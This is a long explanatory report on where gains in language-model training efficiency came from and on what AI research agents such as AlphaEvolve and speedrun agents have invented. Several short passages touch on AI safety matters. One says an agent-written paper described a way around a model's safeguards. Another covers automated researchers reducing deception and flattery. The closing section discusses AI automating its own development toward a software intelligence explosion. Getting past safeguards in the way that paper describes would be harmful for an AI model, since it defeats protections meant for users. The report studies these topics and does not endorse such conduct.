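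In 2025, a Google DeepMind team published a reinforcement learning rule that a program had discovered by training many agents. The rule outperformed the leading human-designed rules on Atari games.

It is also unfair to compare a few weeks of search with decades of human research. The human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study also had limited time, and they mostly combined known parts too.

The early searches used little compute by current standards. A TPU v2 performs about 45 trillion operations a second at its peak, so the search for Lion could have run on 1,000 H100s in a little over three hours. The early searches also covered narrow spaces. Real and colleagues argue that human-designed components bias a search towards human-designed results, and the search for recurrent cells is a clear example.

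However, more compute and wider search spaces may not be enough. According to *OPTScientist* (2026), searching for optimizers in unrestricted code produces many invalid programs, while searching narrow spaces yields only variants of known methods. A larger search also depends more on how well its score measures quality. In Zhao's trial, replacing softmax with a sigmoid in the attention layers raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 percentage points, so a search that relied on loss alone might have kept the change.

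A better way of choosing what to try next could make large search spaces easier to explore. Newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use a language model to propose code changes, which lets them draw on published research without a hand-made list of components.

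## Which innovations produced the gains in efficiency

Most published changes to the Transformer help little when other researchers test them. Yet the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen enormously. Researchers have tried to reconcile these findings by measuring how much compute each innovation saves.

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and it can vary with that level. An old architecture might need three times as much compute as a new one to reach a certain loss, but 20 times as much to reach a lower loss (10²¹ FLOP instead of 5 × 10¹⁹). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes,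 usually by growing, as training compute increases.

### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the total gain from published results. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, amount of training text and score on standard collections of text were known. They started from a formula in which the loss depends on the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

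L = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then treated each later model as if it had more weights and more training text than it really had, by a fixed percentage per year, and fitted the percentages to the data. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, or a little over 14 halvings. Gundlach and colleagues quote the figure for 2012 to 2023, the period the data cover. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. They had not observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data and warned that the calculation ignores scale dependence.

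Anson Ho later described another problem in an article for Epoch AI: the formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and can bias the result, so the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the Transformer produced a 7.2-fold gain, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, so each of two tenfold gains accounts for half of the resulting hundredfold gain. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for about 20% of a 22,000-fold gain, and the rest would have to come from other sources.

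### Replacing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran experiments to find the rest. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |
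| SGD with momentum | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Wave-shaped position vectors | Rotary embeddings | 1.44 |
| GELU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying even these modest gains together overstates their combined effect. The team built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position vectors and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains is 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product is 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

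A likely reason is that the parts of each design suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. An ablation would then attribute losses from the mismatch to the old engine. The same problem affects any history that adds up gains inventors reported separately.

The team then included estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (an architecture in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is roughly 290 times too small to explain Ho's figure.

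### Transformers against LSTMs

To see whether scale could fill the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They chose the learning rate for each architecture separately, using trial runs at 11 sizes. The results fit the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

where C is compute and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however good the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

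This small difference has a large effect over a wide range of compute. Ten times as much compute reduces the Transformer's excess loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match a tenfold increase for the Transformer, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute (10 to the power of 0.093/0.067), so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the newer parts hardly changed the slope.

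### Chinchilla scaling

The second scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 and demonstrated the new rule with the Chinchilla model.

With ten times as much compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues took from Hoffmann's work makes the model 2.8 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much text. They calculated the gain over Kaplan's rule from this formula and did not train models to compare the two. The calculated gain is almost zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

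Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required an expensive series of large runs.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
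|---|---:|---:|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6 | 12% |

The product, 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, is about 3,390, and the team gives 3,360 from unrounded numbers. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total, and better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain the difference.

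The total is much less certain than the ranking. Gundlach and colleagues gave an earlier figure of 6,930, twice the latest one, in their abstract for the ICML conference. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates a line to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the line fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

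The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They tested one alternative, a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse at every size than the one-layer version they used. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had also found a steeper slope for Transformers in a 2021 study of speech models, so the difference probably isn't just due to one team's tuning.

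Some of the innovations in the last row may also be scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture of experts, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assume a 2-fold gain. The two studies' estimates differ, but in both the gain grows with compute.

### Progress without new ideas

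If an innovation is scale-dependent, efficiency can appear to improve for years after the algorithm last changed. Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only trains larger models. If its Transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at first and 100 times as efficient in 2025, a comparison with LSTMs shows a further tenfold gain. Byrnes uses a similar example to argue that Ho's method counts one old improvement as a series of new ones.

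The measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to ordinary Transformers is zero.

The efficiency gains were much smaller for anyone who never used more than 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient at that scale, while ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would make hardware 32 times as efficient.

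### What a small test can miss

A technique that helps only at large scale can fail a small test. Suppose its gain is 0.5 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, meaning it needs twice as much compute as the old method, and the gain grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The technique matches the old method just before 10¹⁶ FLOP, and by 10²² its gain is about 230. A program that runs every test at 10¹⁵ FLOP would discard it.

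*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-dependent advances, which give large benefits only with more compute, from compute-independent ones. It puts the Transformer and mixture of experts in the first group, and layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention in the second. Together, the three compute-independent techniques produced an efficiency gain of up to 3.5 times in small GPT-2-style models. The estimate for the Transformer alone was 20 to 50 times. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) concluded from this work that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

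The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Sanderson and colleagues took their estimate for the Transformer from the training costs in the 2017 paper, where the base model used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the best earlier English-to-German system, a combination of several models, used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. So the Transformer's advantage was already clear in a run that one H100 could finish in about an hour at peak speed. They tested only one compute-dependent technique themselves, multi-query attention. It mainly saves memory when a finished model is running, a benefit that a test of training loss can't measure. They also acknowledge that researchers often first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments.

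Small experiments can also reveal a slope. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, which are older and slower than H100s. The Transformer's steeper slope was visible in models with fewer than 30 million weights. A lab that tests a technique at several sizes can therefore notice a promising trend that it would miss with a single test. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson has similarly argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

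Extrapolation has its own risks. In Zhao's trial, one of the two changes that clearly helped at 1.2 billion weights failed to train at 3 billion. The history of the Transformer shows that a large advance that depends on scale can be easy to spot early, but it doesn't show that most such advances are. Techniques that looked bad in every small test may never have been tested at a larger scale.

### Better data

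None of these experiments compared different training data. Ho and colleagues said their method could not separate better algorithms from better data, and Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's estimates.

Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3, a newer Chinese model, was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions meant to improve its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses as a test.

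Synthetic data can also make progress appear to take less compute than it does. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, a roughly 33-fold gain in efficiency. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT could not have been made without.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress from model recipes and progress from data separately. They chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which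 uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the whole period, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Improving both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is less than the product of the two separate gains, which is 44, so these gains overlap too, although Patel and Han found little interaction between data and recipes in the benchmark scores themselves.

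This result is consistent with the large share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer. Patel and Han used Transformers in every recipe and searched for the best model size for each combination at each level of compute. Their comparison therefore leaves out the gains from switching to Transformers and from choosing model size better, the two scale-dependent changes that account for most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues found. The two studies also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict one fixed kind of text, while better data mainly helps models answer benchmark questions.

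Data quality may matter less for larger models. Patel and Han suggest that poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites research claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. Results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a more varied collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText in this experiment, perhaps because the benchmarks mostly test ordinary English.

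An actual project suggests a more even split. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving might come from four factors multiplied together: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. Nobody has run the ablations that would test these rough guesses.

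### Large steps, small steps and their origins

The Transformer produced the largest gain in these estimates, but the clear insight behind it doesn't explain that gain. Uszkoreit expected self-attention to be faster than recurrence on chips built for parallel work. Gundlach's measure leaves out this advantage because it counts operations, regardless of how quickly a chip performs them. The estimated factor of 352 comes from the Transformer's steeper slope. There is little sign that the 2017 team expected this second and possibly larger benefit, which came by luck.

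Chinchilla scaling came from a process closer to search. Researchers already knew that they had to balance the size of a model against the amount of text, and they found a better balance by measuring many training runs. Much of the progress in data probably came from a similar process, because a team can try a filter, train a model and keep the filter if the score rises. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements.

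The smaller architectural gains arose in different ways. Loshchilov and Hutter derived AdamW from a discrepancy between two formulas, while Shazeer had no explanation for why SwiGLU worked. The compute used to develop a technique does not reliably indicate its value. The published experiments on SwiGLU used about 14 times as much compute as those on the Transformer, which produced a larger gain.

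Compute-equivalent gain also understates the value of some techniques. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, and RLHF changes what a model is useful for. If an old method can never reach a certain level of performance, however much compute it uses, the gain has no finite value. This could apply to residual connections in very deep networks, since training networks without them for three times as long didn't solve their problem. Patel and Han think better model recipes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible.

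An average over techniques hides these differences. Suppose one insight-driven technique produces a 352-fold gain, and nine search-driven techniques produce 1.1-fold gains each. Search would then account for 90% of the techniques. But if the gains multiply, those nine together produce only a 2.4-fold gain, and the insight-driven technique accounts for 87% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If search had also found a data-filtering technique with a 12-fold gain, that share would fall to 64%.

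## What AI research systems have invented so far

Since 2025, systems built on language models have sped up the training of other models, set records in public contests and written papers that passed peer review. As of December 2026, no publicly known technique from such a system compares with attention or residual connections. Most of the results came from search, and most were tuned or recombined versions of methods that people had already published.

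### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop as most of these systems. It is an evolutionary search, like those behind Primer and Lion, but Gemini, Google's language model, generates the changes, which were random in those searches.

As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

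1. It takes programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database.

Suppose the goal is to multiply matrices faster, and the starting program takes 100 microseconds. The system adds a version that takes 92 microseconds to the database if it gives the right answers, but rejects one that takes 60 and gives wrong answers. The system also tries to keep the programs varied, so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

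Specifying what AlphaEvolve should search for can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using it for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### Faster kernels and a new circuit

AlphaEvolve's best-known results for AI are faster kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. It sped up an attention kernel by 32%. It also found ways to split up large matrix multiplications that made the kernel for them 23% faster on average than it was with the rules Google's experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the matrix multiplication kernel's running time fell by 19%, so it accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Halving the training time would take about 69 separate improvements of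 1%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reviews the system's first year. In it, chief scientist Jeff Dean says that Google built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs, which he calls counterintuitive, into the next generation of TPUs. The review also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers.

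These search-driven discoveries are the clearest case of an AI system improving how a company trains a frontier model. Kernels suit this kind of search unusually well because a short speed test is enough to judge a new one, as it was to judge ZeRO.

### A learning rule that is itself a network

The reinforcement learning rule that DeepMind published in 2025 came from a different kind of search, one that used no language model. The rule is a neural network rather than the usual hand-written formula. It receives a record of an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets that the agent should shift its policy and predictions towards.

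The program trained many agents with the rule, used gradients to estimate how changing the rule's weights would affect the rewards those agents later earned, then adjusted the weights and continued. People chose the games, the rewards, and the rule's inputs and outputs. But they left the meaning of some of the predictions open, so the search was less restricted than one that picks from a list of known parts.

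This counts as search under the tests for insight and search, because nobody had a reason to expect that particular rule to work. The rule is less clearly a recombination than Lion or Swish, and it has no known use in training large language models.

### Records in a small training contest

Karpathy's Autoresearch uses a simpler loop than AlphaEvolve's. According to *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU*, each test trains nanochat for only five minutes, so the system can run about 100 tests a night. The changes it found made nanochat train faster, though tests this short can miss techniques whose benefits depend on scale. In a later system, described in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent reads a network's internal state and can alter its data, objective, update rule or architecture within a single training run.

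The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, offers a better comparison between AI systems and people. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. AI agents share credit with people for four of the records. Those four came from fairly shallow changes, such as raising the minimum learning rate, but so did many recent human records. One of the agents also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

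*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from June 2025, turned earlier records into 19 tasks. An agent received the code of one record and had to reproduce the improvement in the next, with or without hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The score was the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered. If a record cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it recovered half. Over 6,840 runs, even the best agents recovered less than half on average, so agents at that time had trouble implementing ideas that had already been explained to them.

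A year later, writing the code was no longer the main obstacle. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, which builds tools for automated research, reports letting two agents work for two weeks on the speedrun's optimizer track, where the aim was to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

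The agents' runs took about 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Even if the GPUs ran at half that speed, the agents used more than 600 times as much compute as the published experiments on the Transformer. The agents' record was 2% better than the human record and combined several variants of Muon that people had recently posted. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

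For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the company removed internet access and compared 18 models in 153 runs. Each run had eight H200s, and the longest went on for more than eight days. To claim a record, an agent had to train its method eight times and beat the target on average by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The best result for some of the models was:

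| Model | Steps to the target | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

The models had similar ideas and differed mostly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the method had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and found that some pairs improved results together. This is a form of research taste, similar to the skill in handling noisy results that distinguished the best people in Jaffe and Sherburn's study.

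Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. It is unclear whether the models' agreement counts as multiple discovery, because the models learned from much of the same literature.

One of Kimi K3's failed ideas was to calculate new coefficients for Muon's polynomial that made the strengths of the main directions almost exactly equal. The loss rose slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890. The difference may be noise, but it fits the earlier evidence that equal strengths are not why Muon works.

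Agents scored lower in other versions of the contest. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. In another comparison, six agents each had a budget of about $10,000 to shorten the training time. Contributors' estimates suggest that people need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. By that standard, the best agents did better than people for the first $3,000 or so, but after that a person would have achieved more with the same money. The gains of two older models disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs.

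### Proposals that look better than they are

Contests give entrants a problem and a way to score solutions. Si and colleagues tested an earlier step in research, proposing an idea. In 2024 they recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed these and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas.

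In the follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea that Si and colleagues had assigned at random. New reviewers then judged the finished papers. Scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. Many of its ideas had apparently sounded original without being effective. Because the models were from 2024, the result is less useful for judging current systems than for showing that rating a proposal can't replace running the experiment.

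Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, scored agents on what their ideas achieved. They chose self-distillation policy optimization as the benchmark, a technique from a 2026 paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Agents that had never seen the paper had to find their own way to get the same improvement. The best attempt achieved 15% of that improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If the human technique had raised a score from 50 to 60, the best agent would have reached 51.5.

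This is the most direct test so far of whether agents can match a human invention, but the standard is high. The human technique was a published success, and most researchers would probably also fail to match it on demand.

### Papers written by agents

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, carries out a whole research project, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. That paper reported that a change to the training objective had not helped, so it contributed no new technique. Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading language-processing conference. People helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. The paper described a way to get around a language model's safeguards.

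Acceptance by a conference is weak evidence of a paper's quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only those that were accepted.

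Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and had researchers who wrote the originals grade the results. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data has become unreliable. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model and separate GPU credits.

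The agent handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and both reviewers said its first hypotheses resembled their own. But they gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In both projects it rejected its most ambitious ideas after small tests, much as Hinton gave up on dropout in 2004. Separate AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agent responded by adding caveats to the text. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

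Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had done the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions like these and how much depends on improving a known score.

### Agents that beat researchers

When the score is reliable and each test takes few resources, agents have done better than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.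 The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and the score. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a similar result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. Their AI agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and tried to improve its score on safety tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on other tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents starting ideas from humans did not improve the results.

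This result is evidence that a person doesn't have to supply the starting idea, at least where good tests already exist. It doesn't show that people's ideas would do worse over several months, because eight hours is too short for most researchers to run many experiments.

Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from its researchers' work at which someone had taken an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest what to do instead. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the person's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the person 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, released five months later, did so 64% of the time. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about eight percentage points. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the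 test is stronger evidence that models improved than that they choose better than people.

### Code, experiments and ideas inside the companies

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

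OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since records began in January 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew over that period, so the increase can't be due to agents alone. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

The same report, from September 6, 2026, announced that OpenAI had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is modest because it doesn't require the system to choose a problem or have an original idea. Over the preceding six months, people had also intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take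 a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

There are no comparable figures for ideas. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write. That share is a poor measure of originality, though, because an important idea can be as short as the formula for a residual block, y = F(x) + x. OpenAI's follow-up in November again measured output by lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability, none of which shows who had the ideas. An Anthropic employee said that people currently have the ideas, and models build and test them much faster than before.

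There are a few reports of larger contributions. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI didn't describe this help as a new technique, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's report on the models' abilities and risks, doesn't mention it.

### Why proofs came first

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can do more than refine what people have done. OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, a news listing, reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help. It also lists papers that OpenAI released in November, one of which gives a new kind of algorithm for linear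 programming, which means finding the best solution under linear constraints. Mathematicians had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

The mathematician Terence Tao objects that current AI proofs lack understanding. This matters in mathematics, where a proof should help people think about other problems, but it would matter less in machine learning, where developers adopted SwiGLU without knowing why it worked.

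A proof is much easier to test than a training technique. A proof-checking program can reject a wrong proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. At the scale of the smaller runs in Zhao's trial, testing 1,000 training ideas once each would take 128,000 chip-hours, and a technique that passed could still fail in a larger model. An AI system can therefore make a huge number of attempts at a proof with the compute needed for a few serious training experiments.

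Mathematicians had also stated these problems precisely long before. Some machine learning problems come close to this, such as the degradation that led to ResNet, which showed up in small tests that needed little compute. A discovery like residual connections is therefore probably easier for current agents than one like RLHF, where the standard scores were misleading.

### Whether a major invention would be visible

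The results from machine learning itself are mostly at the search end of the scale:

| Result | What was tried | Type of discovery | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernels | Thousands of programs | Search | Training Gemini |
| DeepMind's learning rule | Many agents, with gradients to adjust the rule | Search | Games and simulated tasks |
| Speedrun record of May 2026 | About 10,000 runs | Search and recombination | A small language model |
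| Weak-to-strong training | 800 hours of agents' work | Search guided by hypotheses | Did not transfer cleanly to large models |

AI research systems have not invented anything comparable to attention, but this is weaker evidence against their ability than it seems, because such techniques are rare. Suppose the field produces one every three years and AI systems are now responsible for half of them. AI would then produce one every six years on average, and the chance of seeing none in any given year would be 85%. Agents have been able to run long research projects for only about a year. It also takes time to recognize that a technique is important, as it did with attention.

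An AI system's invention could also go unnoticed because a company kept it secret or because only people were credited. OpenAI gains prestige and gives away little when it publishes a proof, but publishing a better architecture would help its rivals. If a researcher develops a model's suggestion and publishes the result, the paper will normally list only human names. Even in the speedrun, where the code is public, the four records that credit an agent don't show how much a person directed it or how many attempts failed.

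An AI invention would be easiest to spot if it spread the way Muon did. In less than a year, Muon went from the speedrun, a public contest with dated code, to openly described large models from Chinese developers. As of March 2026, no speedrun record that credited an AI agent contained an idea like Muon.

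## What insight and search each imply for forecasts

If machines supplied ideas as well as code and experiments, AI would progress faster, but how much faster depends on what finding ideas requires. The most dramatic possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this could plausibly happen within months of AI fully automating its own development.

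Four arguments lead from the history of discovery to a forecast. They start from different premises, and each has a serious reply.

### Insight as the bottleneck

1. The most important techniques came from people with a specific reason to expect success.
2. AI systems can write code and run experiments, but they are worse than the best people at finding such reasons.
3. Automation therefore speeds up only the engineering, until AI has research taste.
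4. After that, few experiments will be enough, and progress will jump.

The third premise rests on arithmetic. If engineering takes 60% of a project's time, and choosing and interpreting experiments takes the other 40%, even infinitely fast engineering would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering and a resulting speed-up in AI progress of only about 1.15-fold.

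The 40% human share need not stay fixed, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. In the example above, more efficient AI alone can never speed up research more than 2.5 times, but cutting the human share from 40% to 4% raises the limit to 25 times.

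The best reply concerns the fourth premise. Good reasons reduced the number of candidates people had to try, but people still had to run tests. Dropout failed its first trial. Developing the Transformer meant testing "countless" variants, and RLHF took five years of engineering and labelling after Christiano had the idea. An AI system with excellent research taste would still need experiments, possibly large ones.

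### Search as the method

1. Many useful techniques came from trying many candidates and keeping what worked.
2. Machines can already propose, run and score candidates.
3. AI can therefore improve AI without human-like insight, at a pace set by the compute available for experiments.

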